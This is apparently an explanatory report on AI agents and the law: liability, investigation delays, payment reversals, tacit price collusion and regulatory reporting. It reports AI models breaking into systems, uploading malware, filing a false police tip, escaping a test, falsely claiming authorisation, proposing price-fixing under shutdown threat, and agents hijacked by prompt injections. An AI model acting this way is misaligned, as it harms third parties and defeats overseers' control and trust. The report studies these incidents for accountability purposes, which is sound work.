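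Price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors, and charging the same price isn't enough. Motive matters less, though it can help prove the agreement. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing after earlier describing it as unethical. That contradiction is worrying, but an investigator would still need evidence of collusion, such as messages between the agents.

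Proving breach of contract usually doesn't require showing why the agent acted. If a provider promises that its agent will never buy without approval, the user needs to prove the promise, the purchase and the lack of approval, but not whether a stock warning or the model's training led to the order. An explanation is also unnecessary in an FTC deception case, which doesn't require intent, and under rules that impose liability without fault.

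Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so the company's decisions may matter more than the model's reasoning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises, some of which rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't complete a task. Anthropic chose the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct, although it found no single root cause. A court could examine a decision like that through emails, test results and witnesses, without deciding what the model believed.

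### Courts can't read people's minds either

It may seem unfair to demand the actual cause of an AI agent's actions when courts convict people of fraud without direct access to their thoughts. People's own explanations aren't very reliable either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it behaves in much the same way.

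The law doesn't need certainty about what someone was thinking. Courts infer people's intentions from motive, habit and their answers under cross-examination, but these kinds of evidence work differently for an AI model.

A person who lies to a customer may gain money, but an agent has no obvious use for money. The nearest thing it has to a motive may be a tendency, learned in training, to finish the task. That tendency doesn't help much in telling an honest mistake from a deliberate lie, since the agent has it even when it behaves well.

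A model's habits are easier to study than a person's because researchers can put the model through the same situation many times. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't show how often either model would act this way in ordinary work.

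Cross-examination transfers least well to AI agents. A human witness remembers the event, has to keep a story consistent and can go to prison for lying. A model questioned later works from the transcript, and a new copy can give a different answer. In 75% of its first answers under questioning, Opus 4.7 said that it had been authorised to access its target, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, its answers always acknowledged that it had not been. In one exchange about a target that was real, Mythos 5's answers became less accurate under questioning. It first put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when researchers asked why it was continuing anyway.

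## Delay: transactions in seconds, investigations in months

An AI agent can make a payment in a second, and people may need months to find out why it did. The gap has four parts:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first wrong action until someone notices a problem.
- **Time to tell the victim** runs from then until the person or organisation harmed finds out. It is zero if the victim is the one who notices.
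- **Time to freeze or reverse** is how long it takes to stop the agent and then either hold the money where it is or get it back.
- **Time to explain** is how long it takes to establish what happened and why.

A slow explanation can hold up a lawsuit, but it doesn't add to the loss. Slow detection does, because the agent keeps spending.

### One faulty payment a second

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to buy data. A fault makes the agent reorder data the firm already has, once a second, at $20 an order. When someone notices an hour later, the agent has made 3,600 payments totaling $72,000. The firm loses another $1,200 for each minute it takes to stop the agent.

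How much the firm gets back depends on the payment method and on who received the money. Assume 90% went to honest sellers, who will refund it if the firm asks. The other 10%, or $7,200, went to a seller who refuses and withdraws each payment 15 minutes after it arrives. If the payments arrived instantly, that seller's account holds only the last 15 minutes' payments, or $1,800, at the end of the hour.

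| Payment method | When the seller gets the money | What the firm might recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Card** | Usually a day or more later | Up to $72,000, if its dispute with the dishonest seller succeeds |
| **Instant bank transfer** | Within seconds | $64,800, plus up to $1,800 if the dishonest seller's bank freezes the account at once |
| **Stablecoin** (a digital token tied to the dollar) | Within seconds or minutes | $64,800, plus up to $1,800 if the token's issuer freezes the seller's address at once |

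The payment method hardly matters if the sellers are honest. Slow card payments help the firm against the dishonest seller because the money hasn't left the card system yet. But the firm could still lose a dispute over the charges if the agent placed 360 valid orders and the seller supplied the data each time.

A US instant transfer is final. The firm's bank can ask for the money back, but the seller's bank normally needs the seller's agreement to return it. Stablecoin issuers often wait for a request from the police or a court before freezing an address, and getting that request takes much longer than 15 minutes.

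### The crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets had this problem long before AI agents did. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of the loss within another 20 minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

During the fall, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, and the future's price began to recover. After the market closed, the stock exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the fall. Neither the pause nor the cancellations required anyone to know the cause. But the cut-off was crude, because a sale at 55% below the earlier price was not cancelled.

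The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission didn't publish their explanation until 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Their staff traced the crash largely to an automated program that was selling about $4.1 billion of index futures for a mutual fund company. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. The regulators' report hadn't mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

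The regulators were slow partly because no single database held all the orders, so staff had to combine records from many firms. The SEC proposed a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, 20 days after the crash, and in July 2012 it ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to plan and build it. The database tracks every order for US shares and listed options until it is filled or cancelled. Large brokers began reporting in 2020, and the last main parts were in place in 2024, 14 years after the crash.

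By then the database cost more than $200 million a year to run, several times what the SEC had estimated in 2016. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report most customers' names, addresses and birth years to the database, because of concerns about privacy and security. That July, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers. At the start of 2026 the database was still collecting orders, but the SEC was reviewing its cost and scope.

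A shared record of agents' payments would probably be harder to build than the Consolidated Audit Trail, because no regulator has authority over all the AI providers, shops and payment companies. It also might not help anyone act quickly. Brokers send their data to the Consolidated Audit Trail by the next morning, so the trail can help explain a five-minute crash but can't help stop it. The trail also leaves out futures, where the 2010 flash crash began.

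### How long it took in 2026

Much of the delay in investigating AI incidents in 2026 came before anyone started looking. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had found the three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest from April. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July.

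One of the three was a security company that scans software for malicious code, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it was one of the two. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and the company's scanner had installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Nobody had to find out who had uploaded the package or why before it could be removed.

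A false tip to the Philadelphia police took longer to come to light, and the police found out only when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a killer.

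Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The dates in the article show a delay of 81 days, the last nine of them after Anthropic had found the tip. The tip did little harm because the site had marked it as spam and it never reached the police unit that vets tips. If a detective had acted on it, police could easily have questioned an innocent person within those 81 days.

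| Incident | Time to detect | Time to tell the victim after that |
|---|---|---|
| **Three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July** | Up to about three months | Three days for the two organisations it could reach |
| **A fourth break-in, from January** | About seven months | Up to about a month |
| **The Philadelphia tip** | 72 days | Nine days |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with incidents of "minimal real-world impact". That describes the damage fairly, but the company was lucky that the site's spam filter worked.

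Telling people quickly can make the explanation worse. Anthropic published its first account of the July break-ins six days after finding them, and later withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. Anthropic says the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. It spent longer on an incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute reported that incident on 4 August, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) followed 80 days later. Victims would probably prefer to hear immediately that something happened and that the cause is not yet known, since they can change their passwords without knowing the cause.

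All these incidents happened during tests, so they don't show how long a provider would take to notice a faulty purchase. A customer would often spot the charge first, but someone whose data an agent had copied might not notice, just as those two organisations didn't.

### Reporting deadlines in New York and California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

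California's reporting duty applies to companies that train the largest AI models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training. New York's applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A bank or start-up that builds a payment agent on another company's model does not have to report under either law.

California's law covers four kinds of incident, and New York's amended definitions are similar:

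- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" causes harm, which requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

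An ordinary financial loss therefore doesn't count. The agent in the example would need about 19 months to lose $1 billion at $20 a second. Even that loss might not count, because a catastrophic risk must also involve particular kinds of conduct, such as theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Philadelphia tip wouldn't count either. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that wasn't designed to make them do so.

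The deadlines wouldn't have helped much in Philadelphia even if they had covered the tip. The nine days Anthropic took after noticing would have met California's deadline and missed New York's, but the 72 days before it noticed wouldn't have counted under either law. Both laws also require a report to the state, not to the victim.

Europe's GDPR is more useful when an agent leaks personal data. It has no billion-dollar threshold, and it requires a company to report most breaches to a data protection authority within 72 hours. But those 72 hours also start only when the company becomes aware of the breach.

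### Stopping the money first

Blycha and colleagues argue that courts are too slow for agents. They write that the law now settles questions about agents "slowly, retrospectively, and through analogue legal processes", if at all, while unresolved losses pile up. They want software to apply legal rules to each act as it happens. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for setting limits in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often won't be able to supervise them live.

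Several measures could limit a loss before anyone investigates. In the example of the faulty data purchases, they would work like this:

| Measure | How it works | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending cap** | The payment company refuses payments above a set total | A cap of $500 a day stops the agent after 25 seconds |
| **Held settlement** | The money waits before it reaches the seller | A two-hour hold leaves all $72,000 within reach |
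| **Circuit breaker** | Software pauses the agent when its activity looks abnormal | A pause after ten payments in a minute limits the loss to $200 |
| **Revocation** | Someone cancels the agent's credentials | The spending stops, but only after someone has noticed |
| **Rule checked at the moment of action** | Software compares each action with a rule before allowing it | A rule against buying data the firm already has stops the first payment |

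A cap on payments has to block them, not just warn someone. On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost about $460 million. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received the trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A faulty agent's payments to honest sellers wouldn't qualify. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a broader barrier, a separate currency for trade between agents. Agents could trade quickly in that currency, and checks could take place when it is exchanged for ordinary money. This would contain some losses, but a seller who needs dollars to pay staff would still have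 to wait for the checks.

Revoking an agent's access can also take time. Some shops check only whether an access token is genuine and in date, without asking its issuer whether anyone has cancelled it. If the token lasts an hour, a faulty agent could spend another $72,000 after the firm thinks it has cut off access. The firm would also have to separately cancel the credentials of any sub-agents that have their own.

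Blycha and colleagues propose a system, built around a registry of agents, that would combine revocation with rules checked at the moment an agent acts. The rules could include the legislation in force at that moment. Some would need only a calculation, such as whether a price is under $30, while others would need software to interpret words. The second kind is much riskier, because a language model deciding whether a purchase was "reasonable" could make the same sort of mistake as the agent it is checking. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question, so their system is still mostly a design.

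Anthropic already uses a narrower check in its own tests. It says that when its software detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its earlier incidents. A similar check in its commercial products would have blocked two of the three break-ins from July. These results are encouraging, particularly because the break-ins took hours, which left time to intervene, but Anthropic already knew what behaviour to look for.

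### What these checks miss and what they cost

The Philadelphia case is a good test of rules written in advance because Anthropic had already given Claude some. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. They didn't forbid submitting forms. Software that enforced all these rules perfectly might still have let the false murder tip through, unless it classified the tip as a destructive submission.

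Anthropic could have forbidden everything except reading, but the model's job was to carry out tasks on web pages. A list of permitted actions can stop actions nobody foresaw, but it also blocks useful ones nobody thought to list. This tradeoff is often reasonable for a shopping agent. For example, a firm that buys data from ten sellers can allow payments to those ten and approve any others by hand.

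Thresholds can be wrong too. US markets had circuit breakers for the whole market in May 2010, but the fall in that month's flash crash wasn't large enough to trigger them. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these pauses halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts prevented some trades at absurd prices, but they also made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth, which probably made the disruption worse.

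Checks also take time. A person who spent ten seconds approving each of the 3,600 payments would need ten hours. Automatic checks are much quicker, and a shirt order could wait an hour without much harm. But even a short hold could ruin a service that sells computing power by the second, because the seller would have to supply the power before knowing whether the payment would stand.

Long holds are therefore best used for payments that are large, hard to reverse or going to someone the customer has never paid before. Small payments to familiar sellers could go through at once under a daily cap. A dishonest seller could still take up to the capped amount, and an investigation could take months, but the customer would know before the agent started the most they could lose.

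## Market-wide patterns that no single record shows

Suppose two shops sell the same shirt for $28, and each uses an AI agent to set its prices. One agent raises the price to $35, the other matches it, and both prices stay there. Each shop's log shows an ordinary pricing decision, and a customer's receipt shows only that a shirt cost $35. Someone has to compare the two shops' prices over time to notice that the shops have stopped competing.

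Some harms appear only when someone puts many records together:

- **Prices raised in step.** Sellers keep prices above the competitive level by watching and matching each other, without an explicit agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the two shirt shops are an example.
- **Correlated errors.** Many agents make the same mistake at once, usually because they run on the same model. For example, thousands of shopping agents might misread the same size chart, while each user sees only one shirt that doesn't fit.
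- **Payments split to hide their source.** A thief shares stolen money among hundreds of agents, which spend it in small amounts at a shop the thief secretly owns. Each payment looks like a normal purchase.

### Pricing experiments

Researchers mostly study tacit collusion in simulated markets, where they can calculate the competitive price exactly. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, a method that tries prices at random at first and gradually favours those that have earned more. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. In the main version, they still gained about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then returned to high prices. But the programs needed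 about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, far more than a shop could run with real customers.

Language models can reach high prices without that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents built on GPT-4 in the same kind of market, with plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other contact, and they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

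Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Prices were highest when the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and lower when they mentioned that a price cut could sell more units. Prices also rose when the researchers replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, so concern about price wars probably contributed to the high prices. Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2.

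Both of these early studies mainly matched each agent with a copy of itself, whereas real sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to care about the present:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
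|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient agent and one short-sighted agent** | 10% |
| **Two agents, one with less data about its rival's prices** | 7% |
| **One patient agent and one Q-learning program** | 2% to 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

This suggests that tacit collusion is fragile, but an October 2026 experiment is less reassuring. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and ran them on 11 different mixes of the cheapest current models from four providers. Each mix was run 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The product cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price was 2.05. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price. If one cut its price to 1.50 while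 the other three stayed at 2.05, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, and each of the others would earn only 0.08.

Lee scored each market like this:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A market scores 0 if its sellers earn what competing firms would, and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. Markets with four Claude agents scored 0.79 on average, those with four Gemini agents 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek agents 0.24. Markets with four GPT agents scored −0.15, but their customers did worst of all. Prices in those markets drifted up to an average of 2.62, so high that the sellers lost customers and much of their profit.

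The four Claude agents kept prices high, while DeepSeek-R1 agents in a market with the same number of sellers had managed only 11%. The choice of model therefore seems to matter as much as the number of sellers. Mixing models made no significant difference on average, and markets with two Claude and two Gemini agents scored 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone. So a regulator can't assume that prices are competitive just because the sellers bought their agents from different companies.

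Knowing which models the sellers use would not be enough either. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that prices also depend on how a firm sets up its agent. Agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, while agents that saw only a summary of their own past profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices.

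These experiments are strong evidence that agents can keep prices high without communicating, because the researchers controlled everything the agents could see. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in real shops, where costs change, new sellers arrive and managers overrule the software. The best evidence from a real market concerns older programs. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two German petrol stations were each other's only local competitor, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

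### What a competition authority must prove

Because matching a rival's price isn't illegal by itself, a competition authority generally has to prove an agreement. Under section 1 of the US Sherman Act, it can use indirect evidence, but that evidence must tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but in *Wood Pulp* (1993) the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove one only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

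An authority with a full transcript of every agent in the market might still find no agreement between them. Each agent may have reasoned separately that a price cut would start a price war, and a human manager may lawfully reason the same way. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

Searching the transcripts for incriminating words could mislead the authority. Lee's agents wrote themselves short notes each round, and terms such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 21% of Claude's notes, 23% of Gemini's and 34% of DeepSeek's. The agents had no way to make an agreement. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price, and the agents called that tacit collusion too. The terms appeared in only 0.1% of GPT's notes, although the all-GPT markets had the highest prices.

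Some scholars think the law should look at what the software does instead of requiring an agreement. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that punish rivals for cutting prices. A regulator could check for this by running a program in a simulated market, but would need each firm's exact set-up, because Bichler's agents behaved so differently under different ones. A smaller change took effect in California in January 2026. People who sue for price-fixing under the state's antitrust law no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action, though they still have to prove an agreement to win.

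An authority has an easier case if competitors gave private data to the same pricing software. The main evidence is then contracts and data flows between companies, which are easier to establish than why a model chose a price. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had used it to share confidential information and reduce competition. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that another large landlord has since agreed to a proposed settlement, and that a court has let several states pursue their own claims.

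### Agents that put their agreement in writing

Agents that can email each other may leave much better evidence than people do. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, had Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 run competing vending machines at one location. The agents were told that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year and that the others would be shut down, according to instructions quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Fable 5's tests. The agents could email their competitors.

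According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordinating prices. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that an arrangement was "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead.

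If two firms' agents agree on a price by email, both firms have copies, so neither can destroy the evidence alone. Each agent's chain of thought may also show that it recognised the arrangement as collusion. Prosecutors rarely get evidence like this from people. In the 1990s, the FBI broke up a price-fixing cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, largely because an executive secretly recorded its meetings for more than two years.

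It is less clear whether an agreement between the agents counts as one between the firms. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related question in *Eturas* (2016). The administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The court held that an agency that knew about the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part, but that sending the message didn't prove the agency had read it. No court has yet had to decide in a leading case whether a firm "knows" about an email that only its AI agent read.

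The US Justice Department seems unlikely to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Morrison Foerster reports that Glad has also told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. The department can offer leniency to the first company that reports a cartel, and Glad urged companies not to wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. Agents' emails could help companies racing to report before others do so much sooner, because a firm can search them in minutes.

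The evidence about Fable 5 is thin. The vending machine comparison had only five runs, and the threat of shutdown may have encouraged extreme behaviour. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Price-fixing also didn't win Fable 5 the vending machine test, where it finished behind both rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5 broke truces with its competitors in a similar simulation, so regulators shouldn't expect a new model to behave like the one before it.

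### Many agents making the same mistake

Suppose 10,000 people each have a shopping agent with a 1% chance of misreading a size chart. If the agents err independently, about 100 people will get the wrong size, almost always between 70 and 130. If all the agents run on the same model and share a weakness, there might be a 99% chance that nobody gets the wrong size and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. Each user faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so examining one agent at a time can't show whether the errors are independent or shared.

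Shared weaknesses matter more when a few companies supply most of the agents. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, estimates in *AI agents* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have more than 84% of the market for AI agents.

The clearest example of a shared bias comes from a simulated marketplace at Microsoft. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulation with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent might search for restaurants, ask several whether they served certain dishes and had outdoor seating, compare their offers and pay one of them.

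The customers' agents accepted the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor measured in the study. If real agents chose this way, restaurants would have more reason to buy faster software than to improve the food or cut prices.

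No single transcript would reveal the problem, because the customer asked for tacos and outdoor seating and got both, perhaps for a dollar or two more than necessary. An investigator would need the offers and arrival times from many purchases to see that offers were winning because they arrived first.

One piece of dishonest text can also affect many agents at once. In the experiment, some restaurants' descriptions contained prompt injections, including a fake emergency notice telling agents to avoid competitors. These attacks often led customers' agents running on GPT-4o or either of two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest restaurant. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected.

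The experiment's customers and restaurants were artificial, and nobody in the market learned from earlier purchases. A real restaurant owner would soon notice that slow replies were losing orders, and a provider could tell its agents to wait for three offers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures probably don't describe today's agents. The experiment is better evidence that many companies' models can share a bias, because every model tested had this one.

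### Splitting payments among agents

Suppose a thief has $90,000 in stolen money and gives $300 each to 300 agents. Each agent buys data 100 times, at $3 each time, from a company the thief secretly owns. The company now has $90,000 that looks like income from 30,000 small sales.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals have long avoided these reports by paying other people to deposit smaller amounts, which is itself a crime. Agents would make this method cheaper, because a criminal wouldn't have to recruit people or trust them with the money. A $3 purchase of data doesn't trigger a similar report.

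Someone could detect the pattern by seeing that all 300 agents got their money from one place and spent it at one seller. But the exchange that supplied the money may know only that the agents shared a source of funds, and the seller's bank may know only that they all paid the same seller. If the thief gave each agent its own wallet, Hodge's analysis of x402 payments would classify the payments as genuine, because the seller has many buyers and no bulk flows from one or two of them.

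### How a regulator could see the whole market

Several competition authorities warned about agents in 2026. In its July opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence reported that companies and institutions it had consulted were concerned that algorithmic collusion could develop if agents began taking part in price negotiations. It recommended watching the sector closely and suggested that the French state's technical experts on digital platforms analyse agents, including through pilot projects.

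Singapore's competition authority warned in November that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). In December the head of Austria's competition authority, Natalie Harsdorf, said that price-fixing by agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026). Neither warning identifies a real market in which agents have raised prices by themselves. Finding one would require data from many companies.

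Regulators can get market-wide data by making firms report their prices or transactions, as US brokers do with share orders for the Consolidated Audit Trail. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change almost immediately to a unit of the competition authority. Reports like these could show that the two shirt shops' prices rose together. They wouldn't show whether an agent set the prices, or why they rose, since the price of cotton may have risen too.

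Who can see the reports also matters. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because sellers could check that their rivals weren't undercutting them. AI agents can read such data much faster than concrete firms could, so a regulator would be wise to keep recent prices confidential.

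Public blockchains already provide pooled data on some payments, showing amounts and addresses but not who owns the addresses or what the payments were for. This data still helps trace stolen money. After hackers took about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025, they spread it across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said about 69% of it was still traceable and about 28% had "gone dark". A blockchain shows much less about the 300 agents buying data, because nobody has reported a theft from which to start tracing.

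If agents carried identifiers, a regulator could count their actions. It might find that 70% of the orders for a faulty product came from agents running on the same version of a model, which would suggest that the agents were making the same error. The regulator would miss agents that use a browser and pass for human customers. It could also overlook a shared model if the identifiers name only the product, because 20 shopping assistants with different names may all run on the same model. If a thief ran 300 agents, they would look like 300 customers unless the identifiers also led back to a common owner.

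Providers could send regulators summaries instead of transcripts. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, an internal tool that has Claude summarise conversations and group similar ones so that staff can see patterns without reading each conversation. Clio helped the company find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, whose conversations broke its rules only when taken together. But Clio covers only Anthropic's users, so a scheme spread across five providers might look insignificant to each of them.

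A regulator could add up figures from several providers without learning about individual customers if each provider used differential privacy, which means adding a random number to each count before sharing it. Suppose a provider's agents made 40,000 purchases from one seller in a week, and the random number is typically about 10 in either direction. The regulator might receive 40,007 or 39,991, which is accurate enough to spot a surge. Adding or removing one purchase changes the chance of any particular result by at most about 11%, so the figure reveals almost nothing about whether a particular person bought something that week.

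The same randomness hides small groups of victims. If a fault made the agents overcharge 12 people, a regulator couldn't distinguish those 12 cases from the random number. The method also can't correct for a provider that reports false counts or never counted the relevant thing. If the summary does show something alarming, the regulator will need the underlying transcripts to find out who was harmed.

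## Whether liability rules could replace inspection

A law could require an agent's provider to refund, at its own expense, any purchase that the user says they never asked for. That would settle the shirt dispute without anyone reading a log. If similar rules worked for most harm from agents, much of the signing of mandates and preserving of transcripts would be unnecessary.

### The argument for compulsory records

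The case for making companies keep records that outsiders can inspect has four premises:

1. When an agent harms someone, somebody should repay the victim, and the companies involved should have a reason to prevent a repeat.
2. Neither can happen unless someone establishes who caused the harm.
3. The records that companies keep for their own purposes don't establish this.
4. Records that the law could require would establish it, at an acceptable cost.

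Blycha and colleagues defend an ambitious version. They argue that there is a "legal attribution gap" between what agents do and the people who should answer for it, and that liability rules alone would make things worse, because a company liable for everything its agents did might stop using them if it couldn't limit, trace or insure that liability. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) asks for less, mainly that whoever controls the logging keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

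Repaying victims and preventing the same harm from happening again are separate aims. An insurer can repay a victim without making anyone more careful, and a fine can make a company more careful even if its victims receive nothing.

Ordinary records also usually aren't enough, at least when several companies are involved. One exception is when a shop charges a card twice for one order, which the bank can see from its own books. Better records would help with the harder cases but wouldn't always solve them. Even with complete records, the AI investigator in Chen's experiment named the right step only 30% of the time.

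The weakest premise is that repayment and deterrence depend on knowing who caused the harm. The law often manages without that knowledge.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied, and got no refund.

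In a small claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, because its chatbot had given a customer misleading information. Nobody examined the chatbot, and Air Canada gave no information about what kind of system it was. The tribunal didn't need any, because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

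Air Canada's liability still depended on fault. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. But it reached that finding without evidence of how the chatbot was built or tested. The airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

The tribunal also held gaps in Air Canada's evidence against the airline. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so that defence failed. It denied Moffatt's claims but gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

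Moffatt's case was easier than many disputes over an agent's purchases will be. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot said, while a user whose agent shops overnight has no such record. Moffatt also knew whom to sue, because one company ran the website, provided the chatbot and sold the flights.

### Refunds and liability without fault

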